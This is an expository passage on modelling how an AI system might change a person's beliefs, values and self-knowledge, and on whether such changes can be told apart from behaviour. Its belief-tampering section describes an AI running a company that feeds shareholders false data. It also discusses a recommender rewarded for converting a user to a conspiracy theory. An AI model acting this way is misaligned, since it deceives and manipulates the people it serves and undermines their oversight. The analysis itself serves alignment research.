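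These markets show that people can become consistent, but not that they discovered preferences they already had. A trader who loses money whenever she is inconsistent has a reason to adopt any consistent rule. She might price bets at their average payoff, which would put both casino bets at 9 chips however she felt about risk. The discovery hypothesis also requires that people who practise in different ways end up making the same trade-offs. Experiments on whether choosing reveals preferences or changes them bear on this more directly.

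Slovic's evidence has limits too. The casino bets had the same average value, and the road programmes required a trade-off between lives and money that few people have to make. Slovic applies his view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and surgery. Nora may therefore have a fixed enjoyment of durian to discover but no fixed exchange rate between money and lives. A model could represent this by giving her a single v for the fruit and only a range for the exchange rate.

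If people build some preferences while answering questions, the person who asks helps build them. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains treatment options helps construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating her. A reward learner that picks which options to compare and how to describe them is in much the same position. The expected-estimate property is also harder to apply to such preferences, because Nora's forecast of what she will say about the road programmes should depend on which question she expects.

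### Experiences that reveal and alter values

Some experiences may do more than reveal v. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without that kind of experience (definition quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Tasting durian is the usual example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the taster learns what it is like and how she values it, which she can't learn from testimony. An experience is personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, falling in love for the first time can be both.

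Becoming a parent is another common example. Suppose that by Nora's present values, life with a child is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5, and life without one is worth 3.5. If life with a child is worth 5 to her, becoming a parent won't change that. If it is worth 1, there is an even chance that becoming a parent will change her values and raise it to 5.

| Worth by her present values | Worth by her values as a parent | Probability |
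| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

If she has a child and finds that this life is worth 5 to her, there is a two-thirds chance that she would always have valued it that much and a one-third chance that parenthood changed her values. Experiencing the life shows her only what it is worth to her now. Her estimate of its worth should rise on average from 3 to 4, whereas if she were only learning about fixed values, the average would stay at 3.

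To represent this, a model needs a separate v for each point in time and a rule for how experiences change it. Her self-estimate m must cover the rule as well as her present values, because she is unsure about both. The model must also specify which values count. A child is worth 3 on average by her present values, so she should stay childless, but 4 by the values she would have as a parent, so she should have the child. Sebo and Paul (2019) raise the same question in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, and it arises in a DR-MDP as the choice between initial and final reward.

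Paul's more basic objection is that Nora can't fill in the table. On the view of rational choice that Paul criticises, a person values an outcome by imagining what it will be like, and Nora can't imagine parenthood well enough. She could ask other people, which works fairly well for durian, where a stranger's reaction gives her some idea of the odds. With parenthood, the people she asks already have parents' values, so she learns about the middle column of the table. If three in four say that it is worth 5, she still doesn't know how many would have said so beforehand. She may also come to care about things that no list of possible values included, such as a particular child's love of trains.

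Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Adaptive utility can't represent this as it stands, because information has value in the model only if it improves later choices. If Nora could taste durian only on the last day of her life, mango would have the higher expected utility. The model would need a separate term for the value of discovery to represent someone who wants to find out anyway.

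## Models that split the human state into separate parts

Adaptive utility lets Nora learn about her own tastes, and Bradley's account lets the sushi diner revise his beliefs about fish. An AI assistant that talks to someone every day could affect her self-knowledge, her beliefs and her values. A factored human-state model therefore has separate variables for beliefs (b), values (v) and self-estimate (m), each with its own rule of change.

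### Building the model

Let x stand for the facts about the world outside the person. Her beliefs b give a probability to each possible x, and her self-estimate m gives a probability to each v she might have. If u(x, a | v) is how well action a turns out for someone with values v when the facts are x, she picks the action with the highest

U(a) = Σₓ b(x) · Σᵥ m(v) · u(x, a | v)

(To allow for mistakes, we can replace R with U in the Boltzmann formula.) Under this rule, her true values are just one of the possibilities she considers, and they affect what she does only through what she learns from experience. So someone who would love durian but has never tried it can behave exactly like someone who would hate it.

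Three rules then update her state, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

- Evidence o about the world changes her beliefs by Bayes' rule, b′(x) ∝ P(o | x) · b(x).
- An experience e of her own reactions, such as enjoying a meal, changes her self-estimate in the same way, m′(v) ∝ P(e | v) · m(v).
- Her values move by a separate transition rule K(v′ | v, z), where z is what she does and what happens to her. On most days K leaves them as they were.

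In the restaurant example, x is whether the food is healthy, and v is the pair (w, c), where w is her weight on health and c is how much she really enjoys the cuisine. She knows w, so m covers only c, and k is her average estimate of c. The news about frying changes b, the tasting changes m, and the talk changes v by making her care less about health. If her values can drift, the rule for m also needs a step that accounts for the drift she expects, as with a new coffee drinker who knows she will come to like the taste.

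### Where the parts affect one another

The model assumes that the three updates are independent, once we know what happened:

P(b′, m′, v′ | b, m, v, o, e, z) = P(b′ | b, o) · P(m′ | m, e) · P(v′ | v, z)

This can fail even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Nora thinks it 50% likely that she likes a cuisine and, independently, 50% likely that a restaurant's cook is good. She will enjoy her meal with probability 0.9 if both are true and 0.1 otherwise. She doesn't enjoy it, so her probability that she likes the cuisine falls to about 0.36. Then a reliable friend tells her that the cook is excellent, and it falls again, to 0.1. The friend's news was only about the world, but it changed her estimate of her own tastes. Updating b and m separately would have left m at 0.36. A model can avoid this error by storing one joint distribution over pairs (x, v) and treating b and m as summaries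 of it.

Wishes can also bias beliefs. Nora gives the food a 25% chance of being healthy, then reads a leaflet that is twice as likely to exist if the food is healthy. By Bayes' rule, her probability should rise to 40%. If she more readily believes what she would like to be true, we could also multiply her odds by exp(λ·g), where g is how much better the visit would be if the food were healthy. If her weight on health is w = 8, then g is 16, and with λ = 0.05 she ends at 60%. With w = 4, she ends at 50%. Persuading her to care less about health would therefore change her beliefs, in this case bringing them closer to the 40% given by Bayes' rule. A health-conscious person who reads more inspection reports is a different case. Her values affect which evidence she gets, but the product formula still describes how she uses it.

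Beliefs can also change values over time. Suppose Nora hears a false rumour that fish makes people ill and stops eating it. After three years without fish, she has come to object to killing them. When she learns that the rumour was false, her belief changes back, but her objection stays. If we hold her information fixed, this counts as a value change, even though a false belief started it. The formula can still describe each step, because the rumour affected her values only through what she ate, which is part of z. It would fail if a belief changed her values directly, for instance if she became convinced that fish feel pain and began to care about them without doing anything differently.

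Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Later research explains much of this as learning and inference. That explanation is hard to fit into the factored model, where Nora's choice follows from b and m. If she already knows what she believes about the world and herself, she learns nothing new about v from her own choice. So either choosing changes v, or v affects choices by some route that bypasses m, such as a gut feeling. The choice rule also leaves out the alcoholic's craving in the bar.

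### Constructive Alignment

The published model closest to this one is in *Constructive Alignment*. Kanwal and Tran give the world a state xₜ, the person a layered preference state θₜ and a belief state bₜ about xₜ, and use one joint transition:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here mₜ is the "interaction structure" (how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions), not a self-estimate. Designers and institutions control mₜ while the AI's learned policy controls aₜ, so the model can separate the influence of optimisation from that of product design. The joint transition lets beliefs and preferences affect each other. Kanwal and Tran note that this often happens but leave the details to richer models.

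The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, subject to five constraints. Inner coherence limits the conflict between her layers of preference, and reflective endorsement limits her dissatisfaction with the trajectory when she judges it by her final preferences. Empowerment under uncertainty, which has no formula, requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

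Bounded influence compares her average preference state under the system's policy π with the average under a baseline policy π₀, using some distance d:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Δ(t) is the whole gap at time t, so δ_max limits how far she can ever get from the baseline, rather than the speed of change it is meant to limit. She may go that far in a single step. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step, so with B = 1 and 100 steps, a change that comes at the start and stays can't be larger than 0.01. Because the formula compares averages, a news feed that is equally likely to push someone to either of two political extremes can have an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the whole distribution of paths, so it would count this feed.

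Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error of each belief that influences her preferences doesn't rise:

E[error(b′ⱼ)] ≤ error(bⱼ)

Kanwal and Tran restrict this to factual error and exclude moral disagreement. They describe the constraint as requiring only that a system not make such errors worse, but their formula is stricter. It compares the person with herself one step earlier rather than with a baseline, so a system that does nothing while a neighbour misleads her violates the constraint.

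Whether honest information satisfies the constraint can depend on how error is measured. Suppose a kitchen is clean and Nora is 90% sure of that. Clean kitchens pass a strict hygiene test five times out of nine, and dirty ones never pass. If the kitchen passes, she becomes certain it is clean, and if it fails, she correctly lowers her probability to 80%. The Brier score, which Kanwal and Tran suggest for forecasts, is the squared distance from the truth. Her error is 0.01 before the test and either 0 or 0.04 after it, for an expected error of about 0.018. Because her expected error rises, the assistant could not show her the result under the constraint. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they suggest for probabilistic beliefs, uses logarithms instead, and by that measure her expected error falls from 0.105 to 0.099. Expected error by this measure never rises for a Bayesian who knows how reliable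 the evidence is.

The model has no variable for self-estimate. If Nora finds out at a tasting that she has always liked a cuisine, the model can only record this as a change in θ, so the tasting uses up the influence budget just as persuasion would. If an assistant flatters her into thinking that she loves opera, the model doesn't count her mistake as an epistemic error, because it isn't about the world state. One could add a similar constraint on errors in m, but checking it would require some measure of v.

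Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They leave open how to divide θ into layers, how to measure conflict, regret, distance and factual error, how large each tolerance should be, and which baseline to use. They suggest that the baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

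### Other ways to divide a person

The main models so far differ in what they keep apart:

| Model | Beliefs about the world | Values | Self-estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR-MDP (Carroll and colleagues) | Part of θ | Part of θ | Part of θ |
| Generalised conditioning (Bradley) | Separate, can change | Separate, can change | None |
| Feature beliefs (Lang and Forré) | Separate, depend on what she observes | Separate, fixed | None |
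| Assistive bandit (Chan and colleagues) | None | Separate, fixed | Separate, can change |
| Constructive Alignment (Kanwal and Tran) | Separate, can change | Part of θ | Part of θ, if anywhere |

Lang and Forré acknowledge the gap that m fills. One obstacle they list to asking an evaluator for her true score is that she may lack full access to her own "reward object", the degrees to which she likes each feature. Their formula for her feedback still uses the true reward object.

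*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives an explicit rule for how values change. Each simulated user has a value vector V and a personal assistant with a model M of those values. One of four sources of change is the assistant's influence, which pulls V towards M with a strength that depends on how often the person uses the assistant and how susceptible she is. Although M is the assistant's estimate and not the user's own, a person who relies on an assistant that learned her values five years ago may drift back towards them. Reward lock-in in the DR-MDP arose because the system gained by preserving old preferences, whereas here an outdated estimate is enough to pull values back.

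In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) split the human state into dimensions such as competence, reliance, bias, agency and metacognition (how well someone monitors her own thinking). They don't assume that these can be measured on one scale or that they change together. Metacognition resembles m, but a person can judge her own competence well and still be wrong about what she enjoys. Their definition of an interaction's effect is more useful for the factored model. They define the effect relative to another history, which needn't be free of AI, and point out that a gap between two histories can widen because either one changes. Inaction is then one of several possible baselines, and the designer has to justify choosing it.

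### Belief tampering in causal diagrams

Causal influence diagrams let researchers look for an AI's incentives without working out optimal policies. The nodes represent the AI's decisions, its rewards and other variables, and the arrows run from causes to effects. If a path of arrows runs from a decision through a variable to a reward, the AI may gain by controlling that variable.

An informal analysis of "belief tampering" adds a person to such a diagram. The reward function she intends, θ*, can change, and depends on its previous value, the state of the world and the AI's last action. The reward function the AI uses depends partly on θ*. An AI that learns directly from the person may gain by changing θ*. An AI that maximises its current reward function while anticipating later corrections may instead gain by keeping θ* as it is. In the analysis's example, an AI that runs a company for profit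 gives the shareholders false data, because they would accept lower profits for lower emissions if they learned that the company contributes to global warming.

In the analysis, θ* is labelled the human's beliefs, but it is also the reward function she intends, so it merges beliefs with values as the DR-MDP does. The shareholders presumably cared about the climate all along and lacked a fact. If they had known the fact and only later begun to care, the diagram would be the same. With separate nodes for beliefs b and values v, a designer could compute rewards from the facts and v. This would remove the path through b but leave the one through v. In practice, the path through b may come back, because the AI has to learn v from feedback that depends on b.

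One remedy in the analysis doesn't require splitting the human state. Developers can use each round of feedback only to train a new agent, so that no agent earns rewards from people it has influenced. This removes the agent's incentive to change people's beliefs or values. But people can then give feedback only after a complete episode, which rules out assistants that learn from them during a task.

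A system can also change people without such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues imagine one rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on the person, so the diagram shows no incentive to control her, yet its random actions may still change her. Their own definition of an influence incentive includes this case, because it requires only that every optimal policy make θ evolve differently than inaction would.

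### Choosing the evaluator

Even if a designer knew b, v and m exactly, she would still have to decide which of them to use when scoring an outcome. Suppose the restaurant's food is in fact unhealthy and Nora's real enjoyment of the cuisine is 5. An assistant has lowered her weight on health from 8 to 4, raised her probability that the food is healthy to 0.75 and raised her estimate of her enjoyment to 4. Staying at home scores 0, and a visit could have any of these scores:

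| Scored by | Earlier weight (8) | Present weight (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her beliefs and her self-estimate | 8 | 6 |
| Her beliefs and her real enjoyment | 9 | 7 |
| The facts and her self-estimate | −4 | 0 |
| The facts and her real enjoyment | −3 | 1 |

If we judge the visit by her own beliefs, it is a good idea with either weight. It scores higher with the earlier weight because false reassurance about health is worth more to someone who cares more about health. If we judge it by the facts and her real enjoyment, it scores −3 with a weight of 8 and 1 with a weight of 4, so the only remaining disagreement is about the weight. An inspector can check the food, and a tasting can give evidence about her enjoyment, but no test of that kind shows which weight is right.

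Using the facts isn't always better. If Nora falsely believes that her dinner has poisoned her, she has a miserable night, and an evaluator that replaces her beliefs with correct ones will miss this unless u includes her fear. Using true values instead of her self-estimate can also justify sending her to the opera against her wishes, on the grounds that the system's estimate of her values is more accurate than her own. If Slovic is right about unfamiliar choices, there may be no true value to use.

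*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, uses different standards for beliefs and values. Its classifier can label a user's beliefs as distorted only after verifying that they are false or unfounded. For value judgements, it looks for a shift that the user doesn't endorse or that conflicts with her "authentic values", and it is instructed that some shifts are appropriate. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the endorsement should come from the user as she was before the shift or as she is after it. Kanwal and Tran's objective raises the same question. The well-being that their system estimates includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, so when preferences change, someone still has to decide which ones count.

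### Bob's case again

Bob's four rewards, which made converting him worthwhile from three steps on, could come from a change of belief alone. Suppose he wants to hear about a conspiracy if it is real and hates being shown nonsense:

| | The theory is false | The theory is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system shows it to him | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob is sure that the theory is false, and converted Bob is sure that it is true, so each column gives the rewards of one of them. The whole table represents Bob's values, and it never changes. If he assigns the theory a probability p, seeing it is worth 200p − 100 to him and not seeing it is worth 10 − 110p, so he wants to see it when p exceeds about 0.35.

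If the theory is false and we judge by correct beliefs, the first column applies at every step, whatever Bob thinks. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the theory scores −300, so the incentive to influence him is gone. A longer horizon only widens the gap. If Bob starts in his natural state, the initial reward objective gives the same totals. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward would keep him one, while correct beliefs still favour doing nothing.

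The result doesn't require a common scale for the two Bobs either. Subtracting 150 from both of converted Bob's rewards reversed the earlier verdict, but here it changes only the second column, which we no longer use. The designer must know that the theory is false. If she is unsure, she can put her own probability into Bob's table, and the same threshold of about 0.35 applies.

If Bob's self-estimate changed, one of the two Bobs is right about what he enjoys. Judging by his true values then also removes the conflict, provided that somebody can find out which Bob is right.

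Now suppose that Bob knows throughout that the theories are false, but comes to love them because he enjoys the company of other enthusiasts. He has no false beliefs to correct, so the real-time, initial and final reward objectives disagree exactly as they did in the original example.

Beliefs that reshape values produce a less obvious problem. Suppose Bob first believes a false theory, and after five exposures he has made friends among the believers and would value the material even if he knew it was false. If we judge by correct beliefs and the values he has at each step, the system loses 100 at each of the first five steps and gains 100 at each later one. Over H steps, that makes

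−100 · 5 + 100(H − 5) = 100H − 1,000

which exceeds the 10H from inaction once H reaches 12. Correcting his beliefs has postponed the incentive from three steps to twelve, but it hasn't removed it.

### Does the split answer the DR-MDP authors' objection?

Carroll and colleagues objected that adding θ to the state doesn't settle which θ should count. Adding it produces a factored MDP, a standard model whose state has several components, with one reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). The most straightforward reading uses θ to determine each step's reward and ignores θ′ without justification. The model also lacks a convenient notation for what natural Bob thinks now about being happily manipulated later.

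The objection applies in full to values even when the state is split more finely. If the state stores vₜ, we still have to choose whether to judge by v₀, vₜ or the values at the end. The split makes this problem worse in one respect, because combining those three options with two for beliefs and two for self-estimate gives twelve possible evaluators, compared with three for θ.

It applies only partly to b and m, because the factored state also contains x and v, which they are about. The designer can compare the beliefs b with x and the self-estimate m with v, so the reward can depend on x and v and ignore b and m. This is still a normative stance, but the designer can at least say what would make Nora's opinion about her dinner correct, though not what would make her weight on health correct.

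The difference matters for ParetoUD, the most cautious of their eight objectives, which considers only policies that score at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. In the variant where the theory is true and the system has court documents to prove it, uninformed Bob can veto the documents, because he scores showing them three times at −300 and inaction at 30. If we count only reward functions with correct beliefs, he loses his veto, and showing him the documents scores 300, compared with −300 for inaction. But if the two Bobs differ in their values, both keep their vetoes, and doing nothing is the only policy left.

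## Telling the three apart from behaviour

Whether the system should show Bob the court documents depended on whether the two Bobs differ in their beliefs or their values. A designer who wants to apply that result has to find out which, mostly from what people choose, click and rate. She faces an identification problem, which is whether the available data, even in unlimited quantity, could single out one explanation.

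### Probability times utility

One rating gave only one equation in Nora's three unknowns. Observing more choices doesn't solve this, because choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

Take the restaurant again, with two possible states: the food is healthy or it isn't. With a weight of 8 on health and an estimated enjoyment of 3, a visit is worth 11 to Nora if the food is healthy and −5 if it isn't. She thinks it is healthy with probability 0.25, so she rates the visit at

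0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × (−5) = 2.75 − 3.75 = −1

An observer who assumes that she puts the probability at 0.5 can explain the same rating as

0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × (−7.5) = 2.75 − 3.75 = −1

This second Nora is more optimistic about the kitchen, but she puts a weight of 6.5 on health and expects her enjoyment of the food to be −1.

Now someone offers her a voucher for another restaurant, which she gets only if inspectors find that the food at this one is healthy. She values the offer at 1. She may think the payout 25% likely and value the voucher at 4, or think it 50% likely and value the voucher at 2. The lower value isn't far-fetched, since a voucher for somewhere else is less useful to a person who has just found a healthy place to eat. The same trick works for every option a. If b(x) is her probability for state x, and q(x) is any other set of probabilities that gives each state some chance, then

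Σ b(x) · u(x, a) = Σ q(x) · [b(x)/q(x) · u(x, a)]

An observer with the wrong probabilities can therefore rescale the utilities in each state and still predict every choice.

Decision theorists call utilities that vary in this way state-dependent. They usually avoid the problem by assuming that some prize, often money, is worth the same in every state. If the voucher is worth 4 to Nora whatever the inspectors find, then her valuing the offer at 1 implies a probability of 0.25. But her choices among such offers can't test that assumption.

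Watching how Nora reacts to news doesn't help either. Suppose she sees a leaflet that is twice as likely to exist if the food is healthy than if it isn't. It raises one Nora's probability that the food is healthy from 25% to 40%, and the other's from 50% to 67%. The visit is then worth 1.4 to the first and about 1.17 to the second, so both go. Bayes' rule scales the value of every option by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Only an observer who could read her ratings on a fixed scale would notice a difference.

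### Unknown biases

Both of these Noras pick the option they expect to be best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that people do this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner f, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that f(R) = π. The planner contains everything between what a person wants and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among people's departures from rationality, so Nora's beliefs and her self-estimate would both belong to f, and only her values to R.

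Suppose an observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is still compatible with her behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs her actual policy. If she always eats lentils, the possible explanations include these:

- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it.
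- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she minimises it.
- She wants nothing, and eats lentils anyway.

A machine that tries to help a person without knowing her reward function can't limit the damage very well. Whatever policy it follows, under some reward function it loses at least half of the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the silly explanations are not more complicated than the sensible one, which would be the usual reason to dismiss them. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce Nora's policy, and a program can build each of the three above from that policy in a few more lines. The sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both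 the planner and the reward function change sign. In the mirror image, Nora has a weight of −8 on health and an estimated enjoyment of −3, and she always picks the option she rates lowest.

They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. One such detail is that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code.

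Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. In practice nobody will mistake Nora for a minimiser, and it is easy to rule that case out with an uncontroversial assumption. It is harder to find one that decides whether she avoids fish because she thinks eating it is unsafe or because she objects to killing fish, since sensible people avoid it for either reason.

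### Inferring the preferences of ignorant agents

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, get further by assuming more. Their agents

- choose by the Boltzmann model, applied to expected utility under their own beliefs, which may be false;
- update those beliefs by Bayes' rule;
- may discount a reward that is d steps away to 1/(1 + kd) of its value, which makes nearby temptations hard to resist;
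- either foresee that they will give in to temptation or don't.

The learner starts by assuming that the unknowns are independent and that all values of each within a fixed range are equally likely. It then works out which combinations of beliefs, utilities and biases best explain what the agent did.

In one example, an agent walks to a vegetarian café by a long route instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. A noodle shop is closed, but the agent may not know that. Perhaps she took the long route to avoid the doughnuts, or perhaps she was heading for the noodle shop and went to the café when she found it closed. The path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but gives no information about how much she likes them if she didn't. The learner keeps both explanations and reports a joint distribution in which a high utility for noodles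 goes with a strong belief that the shop is open.

In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because temptation can explain the doughnuts. Without the assumption about discounting, it would infer that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same paths, 54% (±7 points) also said she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues asked other people to explain single paths in their own words, and the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the model.

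This is evidence that the model's inferences about a stranger's choice of lunch roughly match people's, but not that either set is right. The agents were paths on a grid, so they had no true preferences to compare the inferences with. If Armstrong and Mindermann are correct, we would expect a model and a public that share the same assumptions to agree.

### Joint inference in 2025 and 2026

Later systems infer goals and beliefs together in much the same way, a method called inverse planning. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the formula in full. If g is a person's goal, bₜ her beliefs, aₜ her actions and sₜ the state of the world at time t, then

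P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ Σₛ P(g) · P(s₀) · P(b₀ | s₀) · Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · P(bₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over all the ways the world could have been. The factor P(bₜ | sₜ) is the most useful one for separating beliefs from goals, because it ties what a person believes to what she was in a position to see. If Nora walked past a sign saying that the fishmonger was closed, an observer has some evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from her choices. The probabilities in the voucher example had no such anchor.

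Other systems specify these factors differently. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a fixed rule for how looking into containers changes a person's beliefs about an object's location. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a human builder would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what she did. All of these systems must still assume something about how people choose. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) likens this kind of inference to reward learning from someone who acts optimally given her beliefs.

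In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network with separate outputs for beliefs and preferences. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, which fall into six categories. Each pedestrian picks a category by her preferences, then a place in it that she believes is open. Every place is open, so her only possible mistake is to think one is closed. The network predicts her destination from her inferred beliefs, her inferred preferences and the start of her current walk. A researcher can therefore edit an inferred belief and see whether the predicted destination changes.

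The edits mostly worked. Giving a pedestrian a different preference moved the predicted destinations to places that suited it. Marking a place as closed in her beliefs made it a less likely destination, though Doering and colleagues describe the effect as complex. The network was also about as accurate as one that had the same training labels but could bypass the inferred beliefs and preferences.

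However, those labels were the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, and nobody has such labels for real people. To detect a false belief, the network compares ten past walks with five recent ones. If a pedestrian used to visit a café and has stopped, it infers that she may think the café is closed. This inference is reasonable only because the simulated pedestrians' preferences never change. A real person might have stopped going because she got tired of the coffee. Doering and colleagues call the general problem ill-posed and don't claim that behaviour alone identifies beliefs and desires.

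Leaving out a cause of behaviour has a similar effect. When Alice and Bob share several dishes, a standard inverse-planning model infers that each wanted to eat several dishes. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds their relationship as another possible explanation. Without it, a learner would attribute the sharing to their tastes when the cause was their closeness.

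### The disclosure test

An observer who can give people information has a better chance of telling the three apart. In each of the three restaurant histories, Nora's rating rose from −1 to +1. Now a health inspector publishes a result that she trusts completely. Her earlier probability no longer affects her rating, which becomes k + w if the food is healthy and k − w if it isn't.

| What had changed | w | P(healthy) | k | Rating before the result | Verified unhealthy | Verified healthy |
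| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her values | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | +1 | −1 | 7 |
| Her beliefs | 8 | 0.375 | 3 | +1 | −5 | 11 |
| Her self-estimate | 8 | 0.25 | 5 | +1 | −3 | 13 |

If the assistant had never spoken to Nora, the inspection would have left her at −5 or 11. Only the Nora whose beliefs changed also ends up there, because the inspection replaces the belief that the assistant changed.

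One result is enough if the observer knows Nora's original numbers and knows that only one of them moved. Otherwise, different mixtures can still look alike. If w fell to 6 and k rose to 4, an unhealthy result takes her to −2. She would also end at −2 if w stayed at 8, k rose to 6 and her probability fell to about 0.19. A second restaurant with the same cuisine can resolve this. If inspectors find one healthy and the other unhealthy, and she rates them at r₊ and r₋, then

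w = (r₊ − r₋)/2  k = (r₊ + r₋)/2  P(healthy) = (r − r₋)/(r₊ − r₋)

where r is her rating of the original restaurant before any inspection. With r = 1, r₋ = −2 and r₊ = 10, these give 6, 4 and 0.25.

The ratings have to be on a fixed scale. After an unhealthy result, the optimistic Nora with a weight of 6.5 would lower her rating to −7.5 instead of −5, but this difference identifies her only if a point means the same before and after the inspection. An observer who sees only choices must also assume how noisy they are. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the three Noras in the table would visit the unhealthy restaurant on 27%, 0.7% and 5% of evenings, so telling the last two apart could take a hundred evenings. If the restaurant offered a discount worth 4 points, they would visit on 95%, 27% and 73% of evenings, and two or three weeks would probably be enough to tell the last two apart.

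Trust in the inspector matters more. Suppose the assistant raised Nora's probability by telling her that inspectors take bribes. Her rating may then stay at +1 after an unhealthy result, and an observer who thinks she accepted the result will wrongly conclude that her values or her self-estimate changed. This is a serious problem in Bob's case, because conspiracy theorists often treat official denials as part of the conspiracy. No disclosure can rule out mirror-image Nora, because she responds to every inspection exactly as ordinary Nora does.

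### An acquired taste or a discovered one

In the last row of the table, Nora learned that her enjoyment of the cuisine is 5 and always had been. Suppose instead that it was 3 until the assistant's recommendations got her used to the cuisine, and that she noticed when it rose to 5. Either way, she now has a weight of 8, a probability of 0.25, an estimate of 5 and a true enjoyment of 5. In the factored model, her future behaviour depends only on her present state and what happens to her next. The model therefore predicts the same future ratings for both histories after every possible disclosure.

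Evidence about the past could still separate them. If she told a friend after her first good meal that it was a 5, she probably discovered her taste, since one meal is unlikely to have created it. If she said 3, and the number rose gradually over the next two months, she probably acquired it.

The other kind of evidence is about what would have happened otherwise, such as how Nora would have reacted to the same food without two months of recommendations. Nobody can observe that for Nora, but an experimenter can estimate it for a group. The experimenter could randomly assign half the group to eat the cuisine every week for two months and the other half to eat it once at the end, then ask everyone how much they enjoyed that last meal. If repeated meals only reveal tastes, the averages should be about equal. If the weekly eaters enjoy it more, the meals changed some people's tastes, but the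 experiment doesn't show whose. The average direction of change in self-estimates is also only a clue about groups.

### Do choices change preferences?

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question. In the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and for half a century they took it as evidence that choosing changes people's attitudes. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

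A small example shows how. Someone rates a lamp and a toaster at 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise, and each item is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6 to her. She then chooses the one that is worth more, or either one if they are equal. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Lamp | Toaster | Chosen item | Rejected item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
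| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If her next ratings are right on average, the chosen item's rating will rise by half a point and the rejected item's will fall by the same amount. Her values are the same throughout. The experimenter has only learned something from the choice that the first ratings missed.

A control group can measure how much of the spread comes from this. Its members rate everything twice before they choose, and the experimenter sorts their ratings by the choice they make afterwards. In the example, this group would also show a spread of one point, even though its members had not yet chosen. If people who choose between the two ratings show a larger spread, choosing had some effect.

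Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's mathematical result is wrong as stated, though it holds in a special case. They also note that researchers have found spreading in experiments where people choose blind, so their choices can't reveal what they already liked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, then combined the results of studies whose designs avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The effect therefore seems to be real, although Chen and Risen were right that the classic design can't establish it.

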